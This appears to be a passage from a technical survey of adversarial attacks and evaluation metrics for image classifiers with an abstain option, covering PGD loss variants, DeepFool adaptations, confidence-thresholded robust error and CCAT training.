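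Laidlaw and Feizi also changed the network's activation function. Many networks use ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input $u$, so its gradient is zero there. They instead used softplus, $\log(1+e^u)$, which has a similar shape but is smooth and always has some slope, and they found that it reduced masking. They were following *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), which reports that networks trained to behave more linearly are less prone to masking and so need fewer attack steps during training.

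Gradient masking can also occur without an abstain class. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against L∞ attacks had learned to apply a threshold to the pixels in its first layer. PGD found no adversarial examples under an L2 budget of 4.5, although changes of that size can turn one digit into another. An attack that used only the network's outputs, not its gradients, showed the network was much less robust than the PGD results suggested. Mądry and colleagues suspect that the thresholds had masked the gradient.

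### Steps that jump over a gap

In some places, a thin strip separates the region where the network answers correctly from the region where it abstains. Inside the strip, the correct and abstain logits are both low enough for a wrong class to win. The abstain loss has a sharp peak there, because it pushes down the correct logit on one side and the abstain logit on the other. Training on CIFAR-10 uses only ten PGD steps, so the steps are long, and Laidlaw and Feizi found that PGD could jump over the strip in one step.

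Suppose an image moves along a single line, with distances in units of 1/255 and a budget ε of 8. The network is correct up to 3.4, accepts a wrong label in a strip between 3.4 and 3.9, and abstains beyond that. The loss rises towards the strip from both sides. Ten equal steps that add up to 2ε are each 1.6 long. The attack moves to 1.6, 3.2 and then 4.8, where the loss rises in the opposite direction, so the next step returns it to 3.2. It then alternates between 3.2 and 4.8 until the run ends, without ever landing in the strip.

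A shrinking step size avoids this. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and Feizi use an exponentially decaying step size of $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon(0.8)^t$ for the abstain loss. Counting from $t=0$, the first five steps in the example have lengths of 4, 3.2, 2.56, 2.05 and 1.64. These steps move the attack to 4.0, back to 0.8, then to 3.36, 5.41 and finally 3.77, which is inside the strip. On MNIST, the abstain and sum losses use a harmonic schedule, $\varepsilon/(t+5)$. The interp loss uses a fixed step of $2\varepsilon/10$ on both datasets.

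| | Fixed | Exponential | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.20ε | 0.50ε | 0.20ε |
| Fifth step | 0.20ε | 0.20ε | 0.11ε |
| Tenth step | 0.20ε | 0.07ε | 0.07ε |
| Total length of ten steps | 2.00ε | 2.23ε | 1.17ε |

In ten steps, the exponential schedule covers slightly more than 2ε, the width of the allowed region, but it can never cover more than 2.5ε. The harmonic schedule has no limit, but it needs 29 steps to cover 2ε. On MNIST, the attack therefore continues until the loss changes by less than 0.1 from one step to the next. Laidlaw and Feizi found that they needed both the shrinking steps and the longer runs to prevent gradient masking in the MNIST network during training. In their final tests, PGD takes 100 fixed steps, each a tenth as long as the fixed steps in training, so it would miss only much narrower gaps.

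Both schedules are set in advance. Croce and Hein later built Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size according to the attack's progress. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped rising, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. They compared it with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 networks without an abstain class. With the margin loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 37 of the networks.

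### Local maxima

The last difficulty arises when the nearest accepted misclassification lies beyond the abstain region. An invented example shows how the losses differ. An image again moves along a line, and 8/255 is the full budget:

| Distance (units of 1/255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct logit | 6 | 3.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Abstain logit | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Dog logit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
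| Margin loss | −4 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Abstain loss | −6 | −3 | −4 | −2 | 2 |
| Interp loss, halfway | −5 | −1.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The classifier is correct at 0, abstains at 2, 4 and 6, and accepts the image as a dog at 8. An attack that climbs the abstain loss from the start gets stuck around 2, because the loss is lower on both sides. With the margin loss, the attack passes the highest abstain logit but would stay at 6, where the classifier still abstains. With the switch loss, the attack follows the same path to 6 in the first half of the run. The abstain loss rises from there towards 8, so the attack reaches 8 in the second half. With the interp loss, the mixture at the halfway point rises all the way from 0 to 8, so the attack can then climb to 8 without getting stuck.

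Laidlaw and Feizi introduced these two losses to get past such local maxima. In contrast, when Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of several images, they found many local maxima, but with very similar loss values. They concluded that other first-order attacks were unlikely to do much better than PGD. However, they were maximising cross-entropy on networks that couldn't abstain. An abstain region can separate the correct region from the wrong ones, so an attack has to pass through lower values of the abstain loss to reach higher ones.

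Changing the loss partway through a run also helped against ordinary classifiers. Antoniou and colleagues used PGD to maximize cross-entropy for the first half of the run and the margin loss for the second. This attack was stronger than PGD with either loss alone on all 25 of their networks, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by about one more percentage point on average. Their two losses have the same goal, and changing between them mainly helps PGD search more widely. The switch loss changes the goal, from any output other than the correct class to an accepted wrong class. Antoniou and colleagues also describe an attack by Ma and colleagues that is closer to the switch loss. It maximizes only one of the two terms of the margin loss for the first half of the run, and then the full loss.

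None of the four losses avoids another kind of local maximum, which comes from the choice among wrong classes. Gowal and colleagues give an example with one pixel value and three classes. Within the budget, lowering the value can make the classifier predict one wrong class, while raising it only brings the other wrong class closer to the correct class's score. The margin loss uses whichever wrong class scores highest, so an attack that starts on the wrong side keeps raising the value and fails. With two random starts, the attack succeeds 75% of the time. Gowal and colleagues instead run PGD once for each wrong class, maximizing only that class's lead over the correct one, and this always succeeds in the example.

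The abstain loss also follows the leading wrong class, so it has the same weakness. An attacker could instead run the attack once per wrong class, using $z_k-\max(z_y,z_a)$ for class $k$. If the network were linear, this loss would be the smaller of two linear functions, which has no local maximum below its global maximum. Deep networks aren't linear, so the attacker might still need several starts or a loss that changes during the run.

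### Why training needs more than one loss

Laidlaw and Feizi found that attacks using the abstain and sum losses tend to reach accepted misclassifications in small gaps between the correct region and the abstain region, while those using the interp and switch losses tend to reach them on the far side of the abstain region. This is because the abstain and sum losses penalize a high abstain logit from the first step, which leads the attack towards places where both that logit and the correct one are low. The interp and switch losses let the attack enter the abstain region first and push it out later.

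The difference matters most in training. A network trained against only one of these attacks tended to be weak against another. If PGD always climbs the abstain loss, for example, the training images come mostly from the gaps, and the network learns to answer correctly or abstain there. Few images come from the far side of the abstain region, so training does little to discourage accepted wrong answers there. Training only against the interp loss has the opposite effect.

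Ordinary classifiers have shown a more extreme form of the same problem. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images perturbed by a single step of size ε. The network then correctly classified 95.1% of images under that attack, 90.3% of clean images, and 0.0% of images under PGD. The single-step attack produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network learned to recognise them.

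Laidlaw and Feizi therefore pick a loss at random for each perturbed image they generate in training. On CIFAR-10 they choose between the abstain and interp losses, which worked best, and on MNIST they add the sum loss. The mixture only reduces the problem, because the strongest loss still varies from one trained network to another. They test each network with all four losses and count an image as vulnerable if any attack succeeds. They also test it with two attacks based on DeepFool, which they left out of training so that they could test the network against an unfamiliar method.

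## DeepFool against a classifier with an abstain class

Laidlaw and Feizi based their other two attacks on DeepFool, an older method whose aim differs from PGD's. PGD searches within a fixed budget ε, while DeepFool has no budget. As Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the problem, the attack looks for the smallest perturbation $r$ that changes the label:

$$\min_{r}\|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)\neq f(x)$$

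*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) calls PGD a fixed-budget attack and DeepFool a minimum-norm attack. A fixed-budget attack shows only whether it succeeded at one value of ε. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, so a single run shows how many images it succeeds on at any budget. If the distances for three images are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, the attack succeeds on one of them at a budget of 0.03 and on two at a budget of 0.06.

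### Stepping to the nearest boundary

For a wrong class $k$, write $g_{k,y}=z_k-z_y$ for its lead over the correct class. The lead is negative as long as the correct class scores higher. If the logits were linear functions of the pixels, the boundary where $g_{k,y}=0$ would be flat, and its distance would be the size of the gap divided by how fast the gap can close. Under the L2 norm, that rate is the length of the gradient. Under the L∞ norm, which Laidlaw and Feizi use, every pixel value may move by the same amount, so the rate is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient, $\|\nabla g_{k,y}\|_1$. The shortest step to the boundary is then

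$$r=\frac{|g_{k,y}|}{\|\nabla g_{k,y}\|_1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla g_{k,y})$$

The logits of a real network aren't linear, so this step usually lands near the boundary rather than on it, and DeepFool repeats the process until the label changes. In each iteration, it computes all the logits and their gradients at the current image, treats the logits as linear, finds the wrong class with the nearest boundary, and steps to that boundary. An image exactly on a boundary is a tie, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to move the image across.

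The nearest boundary may not belong to the wrong class with the highest logit. Suppose dog's logit is 1 below the correct class's, and the absolute values in the gradient of that gap add up to 4. For ship, the gap is only 0.5, but the absolute values in its gradient add up to 1. Dog's boundary is then 0.25 away and ship's is 0.5 away, so DeepFool moves towards dog. PGD with the margin loss would raise ship's logit instead. DeepFool needs a gradient for every logit at each step to make this comparison, while PGD needs only one gradient per step.

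DeepFool still compared well with the methods of its time. On one CIFAR-10 network, its average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's L2 norm. The average was 2.4% for the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues and 12% for the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. DeepFool usually finished in fewer than three steps and took about 1.1 seconds per image, while the optimisation method took more than 50 seconds.

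Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. Each step is the shortest one from the current image rather than from the clean image, so the steps can add up to a longer perturbation than necessary.

### Three changes for the abstain class

Unmodified DeepFool could step into the abstain region and stop there. Laidlaw and Feizi's simpler version makes three changes:

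- It measures each wrong class's lead over the higher of the correct and abstain logits, $z_k-\max(z_y,z_a)$.
- It never picks abstain as the class to move towards.
- It continues until the classifier accepts a wrong label.

For the leading wrong class, the new lead equals the abstain loss used with PGD. However, each step still considers only one boundary per wrong class, the one it shares with the correct class or with abstain, whichever has the higher logit.

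A made-up example with a two-pixel picture and linear logits shows the consequence. Dog's logit is 1 below the correct class's logit and 0.8 below abstain's, so the classifier answers correctly. Dog's logit minus the correct logit has gradient (2, 2), and dog's logit minus the abstain logit has gradient (3, −1). The correct logit is the highest, so the simple version considers only the boundary between dog and the correct class. That boundary is 1/(2 + 2) = 0.25 away, and the step is (0.25, 0.25).

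| Total perturbation | Dog minus correct | Dog minus abstain | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | −0.8 | correct |
| (0.25, 0.25) | −1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0 | −0.8 + 0.75 − 0.25 = −0.3 | abstains |
| (0.325, 0.175) | −1 + 0.65 + 0.35 = 0 | −0.8 + 0.975 − 0.175 = 0 | three-way tie |

After the first step, dog's logit equals the correct class's but is still 0.3 below abstain's. Abstain now has the highest logit, so the attack continues with a step to the boundary between dog and abstain, which is 0.3/4 = 0.075 away. The step, (0.075, −0.075), leaves dog's logit equal to the correct class's. The total perturbation now matches the last row, and increasing it by DeepFool's usual 2% would give dog the highest logit.

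The second step can also undo part of the first. Suppose the gradient of dog's lead over the correct class is (1, 3) instead, and everything else stays the same. The first two steps don't change, but the second now leaves dog 0.15 behind the correct class. A third step takes the attack to (0.3625, 0.2125). A perturbation of (0.34, 0.22) would have reached both boundaries, so the attack's perturbation is about 7% larger than necessary.

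Laidlaw and Feizi's printed formula for DeepFool's step appears to have the wrong sign. They reverse the gap, taking the correct logit minus the wrong one, and then add a step that increases it. In the first two-pixel example, that gap is +1 and its gradient is (−2, −2), so the printed step is (−0.25, −0.25), which moves away from the boundary and doubles the gap to 2. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the gradient of the wrong logit minus the correct one, which gives (0.25, 0.25). A minus sign in front of the printed step would make the two formulas agree. The mistake is probably only in the text, because the simple version fooled the CARL networks on many more images than they mislabelled without an attack.

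### Crossing both boundaries in one step

Laidlaw and Feizi's second version, DeepFool-Abstain, includes both boundaries in every step. Write $g_{k,a}=z_k-z_a$ for the lead of wrong class $k$ over abstain. For each wrong class, the attack looks for the step δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_\infty \quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{aligned}
g_{k,y}+\nabla g_{k,y}\cdot\delta &\ge 0\\
g_{k,a}+\nabla g_{k,a}\cdot\delta &\ge 0
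\end{aligned}$$

Under the linear approximation at the current image, the constraints require the logit of class $k$ to reach the logits of both the correct class and the abstain class. The printed signs are right here because each difference is the logit of class $k$ minus one of the other two.

In the first two-pixel example, a step $(u,v)$ has to satisfy $2u+2v\ge1$ and $3u-v\ge0.8$. Adding the first constraint to twice the second gives $8u\ge2.6$, so $u$ must be at least 0.325. At $u=0.325$, the constraints allow only $v=0.175$. The smallest step is therefore (0.325, 0.175). DeepFool-Abstain reaches it in one step, while the simple version needs two. With the gradient (1, 3), the same calculation gives (0.34, 0.22), which the simple version misses.

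If the shortest step to one boundary also crosses the other, the extra constraint makes no difference. Otherwise, the smallest step meets both constraints exactly, so finding it means solving two linear equations. Laidlaw and Feizi use a 1973 algorithm by James Cadzow that finds the smallest L∞ solution to a set of linear equations in time proportional to the number of pixel values. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, such a solution can move all but one value up or down by the full amount and set the last so that both equations hold. In the example, the first pixel moves by the full 0.325 and the second moves by the amount needed to satisfy both equations.

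DeepFool-Abstain still relies on the linear approximation, which can be badly wrong when the abstain region is wide. In the earlier example of an image moving along a line, the classifier accepts the label dog only at a distance of 8, on the far side of the abstain region. At the start of the line, moving forward narrows the gap between the logits for dog and the correct class but widens the gap between those for dog and abstain. Extrapolating linearly from the logits at 0 and 2 places dog's boundary with the correct class about 3.4 ahead and its boundary with abstain 4 behind. Under this approximation, no step along the line satisfies both constraints.

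For an image with thousands of pixel values, some step almost always satisfies both, but it may exceed the budget or lead away from the far side of the abstain region. Neither version of DeepFool has an equivalent of PGD's interp and switch losses, which can take an attack through that region.

### What a budget does to the smallest perturbation

Laidlaw and Feizi wanted to know whether an accepted misclassification exists within ε, not how far away the nearest one is. DeepFool-Abstain therefore projects the image back into the allowed region after every step, as PGD does. In their tests, it runs for up to 50 steps.

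The projection turns the method into a fixed-budget attack that uses DeepFool's steps. If the nearest accepted misclassification is outside the budget, the attack fails and gives no estimate of the distance. If it succeeds, it stops at the first accepted misclassification it finds, which may not be the closest. Small steps are still useful because the projection cuts off less of each one.

Under the L∞ norm, projection limits the change to each pixel separately, so it can alter the direction of a perturbation as well as its size. With a budget of 0.3, the two-pixel solution (0.325, 0.175) becomes (0.3, 0.175). The score for dog is then 0.05 below the score for the correct class and 0.075 below the score for abstain, so the classifier abstains. The next step leads back to (0.325, 0.175), and the projection clips it to (0.3, 0.175) again. The attack fails because no perturbation within the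 budget satisfies both constraints. On a real network, the gradients would be different at the new image, so later steps might still find a perturbation at the edge of the budget that produces a wrong answer.

Another approach is to run DeepFool without a limit and shrink the result, as *Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025) does with perturbations longer than ε. The shrunken perturbation can change the label only if DeepFool went further than necessary, because any perturbation shorter than the smallest one that changes the label leaves it unchanged.

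Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, found that DeepFool's perturbations are often larger than necessary. On a CIFAR-10 network, the share of images fooled fell sharply only once they had shrunk the perturbations to about 90% of their original size. Against a classifier with an abstain class, shrinking the perturbation also risks moving the image back into the abstain region.

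### DeepFool's standing among newer attacks

DeepFool can move in the wrong direction as well as too far. Under the L2 norm, the shortest perturbation to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, who include one of DeepFool's inventors, measured the cosine of the angle between DeepFool's perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary. The cosine would be 1 for the shortest perturbation. It averaged 0.89 on a small CIFAR-10 network, but only 0.14 and 0.21 on two larger ones.

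SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool until the label changes, then keeps only the part of the perturbation perpendicular to the boundary at that point. If this restores the original label, it repeats the process. On a large CIFAR-10 network, it reduced the median L2 perturbation from DeepFool's 0.26 to 0.09 and raised the number of gradient computations from 14 to 25. ALMA, the best of the other attacks in the SuperDeepFool paper's tests on that network, reached 0.10 with 100 gradient computations.

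The correction would need changes to work on a classifier that can abstain, because the nearest accepted misclassification may be at a corner where two boundaries meet, as in the two-pixel example. The shortest path to a corner is usually not perpendicular to either boundary.

The widest comparison is *AttackBench*, which tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowed each up to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. For every image, Cinà and colleagues took the smallest perturbation that any attack had found. They then scored each attack by how close its results came to these across all budgets, with 100% for an attack that always matched them. DeepFool was among the five lowest-scoring attacks on CIFAR-10 under both norms:

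| Norm | DeepFool | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 46.8% | 97.6% (a version of Auto-PGD) |
| L2 | 40.6% and 32.3% (two implementations) | 92.9% (DDN) |

Even the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues scored 62.9% under the L∞ norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's L∞ perturbations were only about a third to a half as large as that method's. But they ran the one-step method with a single perturbation size for all the images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. Cinà and colleagues instead searched for the smallest size that worked on each image.

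DeepFool scores low partly because it stops as soon as the label changes. Under the L∞ norm, it used only about 260 of its 2,000 passes and did not use the rest to search for a smaller perturbation.

Recent work has mostly moved on to other attacks. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarize the benchmark in *Evaluating the Evaluators* and list σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD as the consistent leaders. They also warn that the same attack can perform very differently across software libraries. Auto-PGD fell from 90.9% to 26% in one comparison, so DeepFool's exact scores may also depend on the implementation.

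In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined several minimum-norm attacks to get closer to the smallest perturbation than any one of them could. They left DeepFool out of their pool of seven methods, but they used its central idea in their minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD, which chooses its starting budget using a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, much like the one DeepFool uses for its steps. DeepFool also inspired FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the set that researchers most often use to rank defences.

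The benchmark results don't support using DeepFool alone to measure how small a perturbation can fool a classifier, though *QShield* (2026) still describes it as a valuable tool for that purpose. As Scionis and colleagues note, the distance any such attack finds is only an upper limit on the smallest distance that would work. DeepFool's limits are often much too high, so a researcher who relied on them would overestimate the classifier's robustness.

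These comparisons don't rank DeepFool-Abstain, because they count any changed label as a success. *AttackBench* even includes Stutz and colleagues' confidence-threshold classifier, but ignores its option to abstain. Newer minimum-norm attacks could be adapted to require a wrong label rather than an abstention, and they might well find smaller perturbations than either version of DeepFool. A weak DeepFool attack does little harm to Laidlaw and Feizi's tests, because it can only add to the successes of the four PGD attacks.

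## The view that errors should be counted among accepted inputs

A lender loses money only on the loans it grants. If its model approves only applicants it is confident will repay, the lender needs to know how many of them will default. An error rate that includes rejected applicants doesn't measure this. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) gives this example, and Stutz and colleagues score image classifiers in much the same way. They count the attacker's successes as a share of the inputs the classifier accepts. They also fix in advance how often the classifier may abstain on clean inputs, since it could otherwise score well by answering only the easiest ones.

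### Confidence-thresholded robust error

Write $c(x)$ for the confidence, the highest class probability, and $f(x)$ for the class that has it, whether or not the classifier abstains. For a threshold τ and N test images, Stutz and colleagues define the confidence-thresholded robust error as

$$\text{RErr}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\;c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_n+\delta)\neq y_n\}}{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau\}}$$

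The numerator counts the images for which some perturbation within the budget gets a wrong label with confidence of at least τ. Laidlaw and Feizi's adversarial error counts the same images, because it also counts accepted misclassifications. The denominator counts the images for which at least one version within the budget, which may be the clean image, reaches confidence τ, whatever its label. If τ is 0, the classifier accepts everything and the formula gives the standard robust error, the share of images for which some perturbation within the budget gets a wrong label.

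In the 100-image example, the groups contribute as follows:

| Images | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 50 always correct | 0 | 50 |
| 20 on which the attacker can only force abstention | 0 | 20 |
| 15 on which the attacker can produce an accepted misclassification | 15 | 15 |
| 10 on which the classifier always abstains | 0 | 0 |
| 5 already wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 90 |

The score is 20/90, or 22.2%. The same classifier has an adversarial error of 20% and a robust risk with detection of 30%. The new score always lies between these two measures. Let E be the share of images with an accepted misclassification and M the share with no accepted version. The score is E/(1 − M), which is at least E. Tramèr's measure includes both groups, so it is at least E + M. This sum is never smaller than E/(1 − M), because (E + M)(1 − M) exceeds E by M(1 − E − M).

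Nobody can compute the two maxima exactly for a deep network, so Stutz and colleagues check each clean test image and the most confident adversarial version of it that any of their attacks found. An image counts in the numerator if the classifier accepts and misclassifies either version, and in the denominator if it accepts either version. The estimated score can be too low if a weak attack makes the numerator too small, or too high if overlooking an accepted version makes the denominator too small.

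This procedure counts a case that many evaluations of detectors miss. Suppose the network would mislabel a clean image but abstains because its confidence is low. An attacker can then raise the confidence, without changing the label, until the network accepts the image. Evaluations that attack only correctly labelled images never count this as a success, and they also leave out mistakes on clean images. The difference can be large. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the rate of accepted adversarial examples was 47.6% when Stutz and colleagues counted only images that the network had labelled correctly, but the confidence-thresholded robust error was 62.7%.

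### Fixing the rate of abstention

The score depends on τ, so a fair comparison needs a rule for choosing it. Stutz and colleagues allow abstention on at most 1% of correctly classified clean images, both for their confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) and for every network they compare it with. They check this on 1,000 test images that are not used in the attacks. They consider it unacceptable to lose many correct answers on clean images to protect against attacks. Laidlaw and Feizi's CARL classifier that abstains on 30% of clean images would almost certainly break this rule.

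Because the rule uses only clean images, a designer can't tune the threshold to a particular attack. The rule also allows a fair comparison between networks whose typical confidence differs. On MNIST, it gave a threshold of 0.98 for a normally trained network, 0.85 for CCAT and 0.51 for a network trained against attacks in three norms. A single threshold for all three would have made some abstain far more often than others.

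Papers on detection often report the area under the ROC curve instead. This curve plots the share of correctly classified clean images the classifier accepts against the share of successful adversarial examples it accepts, at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen clean image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen adversarial example. Stutz and colleagues do not report it as a main result because it averages over thresholds nobody would use, such as one that discards half of the correct answers.

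Their own experiments show that the two measures can rank classifiers differently. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, one version of CCAT had an area of 0.74 and a robust error of 43.0%, while another had an area of 0.64 and a robust error of 32.8%. A designer who went by the area would have picked the first version, even though it accepts more mistakes at the threshold in use.

Fixing a low rate matters more than setting it at exactly 1%. When Stutz and colleagues allowed the classifier to reject 5% of the inputs it classified correctly, instead of 1%, CCAT's robust error on SVHN fell only from 39.1% to 36.5%.

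### What drops out of the fraction

An image with no accepted version counts in neither the numerator nor the denominator. If the example classifier also abstained on every version of the 15 vulnerable images, its score would fall from 22.2% to 5/75, or 6.7%, although it would give 15 fewer correct answers on clean images. If it abstained on everything, both sums would be zero and it would have no score. A classifier that answered only one easy image could score a perfect 0%.

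The 1% rule is meant to prevent this, and it is strict. The example classifier labels 85 clean images correctly and abstains on 10. It satisfies the rule only if the network would have mislabelled all 10, because abstaining on even one that it would have labelled correctly loses 1 correct answer in 86, which is more than 1%.

However, the rule doesn't limit abstention on images that the network would get wrong. For example, a poor network might label 40 of 100 images correctly, with high confidence and under every perturbation, and always abstain on the other 60, which it would otherwise mislabel. It loses no correct answers, so it passes, and its robust error is 0/40. The problem is visible in its natural error of 60%, which is a good reason to report the two figures together.

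The 20 images on which the attacker can force abstention stay in the denominator because the classifier accepts their clean versions. They lower the score just as the 50 secure images do, so an attacker gets no credit for forcing abstention.

### Why the attack should maximise confidence

Stutz and colleagues' attack, as noted earlier, raises the probability of the most likely wrong class. It runs PGD on the objective

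$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{k\neq y}\;p_k(x+\delta)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. They call the attack PGD-Conf. The usual cross-entropy objective only lowers the probability of the correct class, so the label can change while every wrong class stays below the threshold.

CCAT makes this outcome common, because its training pushes attacked images towards equal probabilities. On MNIST, with an L∞ budget of 0.3, PGD with cross-entropy changed the label of every image, but the robust error at the 1% threshold was 0.2%, the same as without an attack. PGD-Conf produced wrong labels on only 45.9% of the images, but its robust error was 7.1%. PGD-Conf also ran longer, for 1,000 steps against 200, but extra steps would hardly have helped the cross-entropy attack, which had already changed every label and was not optimizing for confidence in the wrong ones.

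Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot had proposed a similar attack in *Evaluation Methodology for Attacks Against Confidence Thresholding Models* (2019). Their method runs a separate attack towards each wrong class and keeps the most confident result. The CleverHans software library includes it under the name MaxConfidence. According to the library's documentation, *attacks module*, the method gives the highest possible failure rate for every threshold above 0.5 if the underlying search is perfect.

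The limit of 0.5 follows from the probabilities adding up to one. If a wrong class has a probability above 0.5, no other class can exceed it, so for thresholds above 0.5 the attack succeeds whenever the most probable wrong class passes the threshold. Below 0.5, a wrong class can pass the threshold and still lose to the correct class. At a threshold of 0.4, for example, an image with probabilities of 0.42 for dog and 0.50 for cat, the correct class, is accepted as a cat. Above 0.5, an evaluator can use one set of adversarial images for every threshold and plot the failure rate against the threshold without repeating the attack.

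With ten classes, that method needs nine runs per image. PGD-Conf needs only one because it targets whichever wrong class scores highest at each step. It can therefore get stuck on a poor target, as in the example that Gowal and colleagues gave for the margin loss.

### Backtracking, momentum and the zero start

Confidence is harder to maximize than cross-entropy on a CCAT network, because the probabilities are nearly equal over much of the allowed region and the gradient is small. Stutz and colleagues changed three parts of PGD to address this.

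With backtracking, the attack computes the new image at each step and moves to it only if the confidence in a wrong class has risen. Otherwise it stays where it is and divides the step size by 1.1. This stops PGD from jumping back and forth across a narrow peak, but it requires one more pass through the network per step. Laidlaw and Feizi set their step-size schedules in advance, whereas backtracking shrinks the step size only when the attack stops making progress.

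With momentum, the attack computes each direction by adding 0.9 of the previous direction to 0.1 of the sign of the current gradient. Contributions for a pixel build up when its gradient keeps the same sign and largely cancel out when the sign keeps changing, so the attack moves steadily in directions that have been useful for several steps.

With the zero start, the attack begins at the clean image instead of a random point. A random point drawn evenly from an L∞ region is almost always near its edge, because at least one of the 3,072 pixel values is almost certain to have changed by nearly ε. CCAT trains the network to give equal probabilities there, so the attack would begin on a plateau. Stutz and colleagues choose the size of their random starting perturbations evenly between 0 and ε. This puts more of the starting points near the clean image, but a perturbation of half ε is already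 far out on the plateau.

The effect of each change shows in their tests on SVHN, where every row is a single run per image:

| Attack | Start | Steps | Robust error, standard adversarial training | Robust error, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No momentum or backtracking | clean image | 300 | 30.8% | 2.6% |
| Momentum only | clean image | 300 | 38.1% | 2.6% |
| Momentum and backtracking | clean image | 200 | 46.2% | 5.0% |
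| Momentum and backtracking | clean image | 1,000 | 49.9% | 22.8% |
| Momentum and backtracking | random | 2,000 | 51.8% | 5.2% |

The first three attacks need about the same amount of computation. On the CCAT network, momentum alone did not help, and backtracking helped only in long runs from the clean image. The adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to these choices, and a random start worked slightly better against it. An evaluator who tuned the attack on that network and then used it on CCAT could have reported an error of 5% instead of 23%, and many restarts raise the error further.

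### The defence behind the attack

Standard adversarial training teaches a network to be confident in the correct class everywhere within the budget. Stutz and colleagues suspect that this is why such networks fail just outside it: there is no sensible way to extend high confidence to images that the training never covered. Equal probabilities are easier to extend. CCAT therefore trains on batches that are half clean images and half images attacked by PGD-Conf, and gives each attacked image the target

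$$\tilde{y}=\lambda\,e_y+(1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda=\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

where $e_y$ puts all the probability on the correct class, K is the number of classes, and ρ, set to 10, controls how fast the target changes. With ten classes, the target for the correct class is 1 on the clean image, 0.41 at a tenth of the budget, and 0.10 at half the budget and beyond. The drop is steep enough that the network may abstain after a very small change.

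A simple problem in the CCAT paper shows what abstention makes possible. Two points lie exactly ε apart and belong to different classes, and 30% of the data sits at the first. Standard adversarial training requires each point's label to hold at the other point too. Both requirements can't be met, so the trained classifier predicts the more common class at both points and mislabels 30% of the clean data. CCAT only trains toward equal probabilities at distance ε, which doesn't outweigh the clean labels, so its classifier gets both points right.

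CCAT was meant to improve robustness to attacks not used in training. On SVHN, CCAT trained only on L∞ perturbations had a robust error of 29.0% under an L2 budget of 2, compared with 99.4% for standard adversarial training. Against the L∞ attacks used in training, CCAT did better than standard adversarial training on SVHN but somewhat worse on CIFAR-10, where its robust error was 68.4%, compared with 62.7% for standard adversarial training.

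### Selective risk and coverage under attack

Research on selective classification, which studies when a model should decline to answer, uses two related quantities. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted inputs that it mislabels. Sournac and colleagues apply both to attacked images. If $u$ is an uncertainty score, $\tilde{x}_n$ is the attacked version of image $n$, and the classifier accepts when $u\le\tau$, then

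$$\text{cov}^{\text{adv}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\mathbf{1}\{u(\tilde{x}_n)\le\tau\},\qquad \text{risk}^{\text{adv}}=\frac{\sum_{n}\mathbf{1}\{u(\tilde{x}_n)\le\tau \text{ and } f(\tilde{x}_n)\neq y_n\}}{\sum_{n}\mathbf{1}\{u(\tilde{x}_n)\le\tau\}}$$

Their stated aim is to minimise risk while keeping coverage above a target. This target limits abstention on attacked inputs, whereas Stutz and colleagues limit it on clean ones, so forced abstention now counts against the classifier. If the attacker in the 100-image example forces all 20 possible abstentions, the classifier accepts 70 images and mislabels 20 of them, so coverage is 70% and risk is 28.6%. If the attacker leaves those 20 images alone, coverage is 90% and risk is 22.2%. The classifier would meet an 80% coverage target only in the second case.

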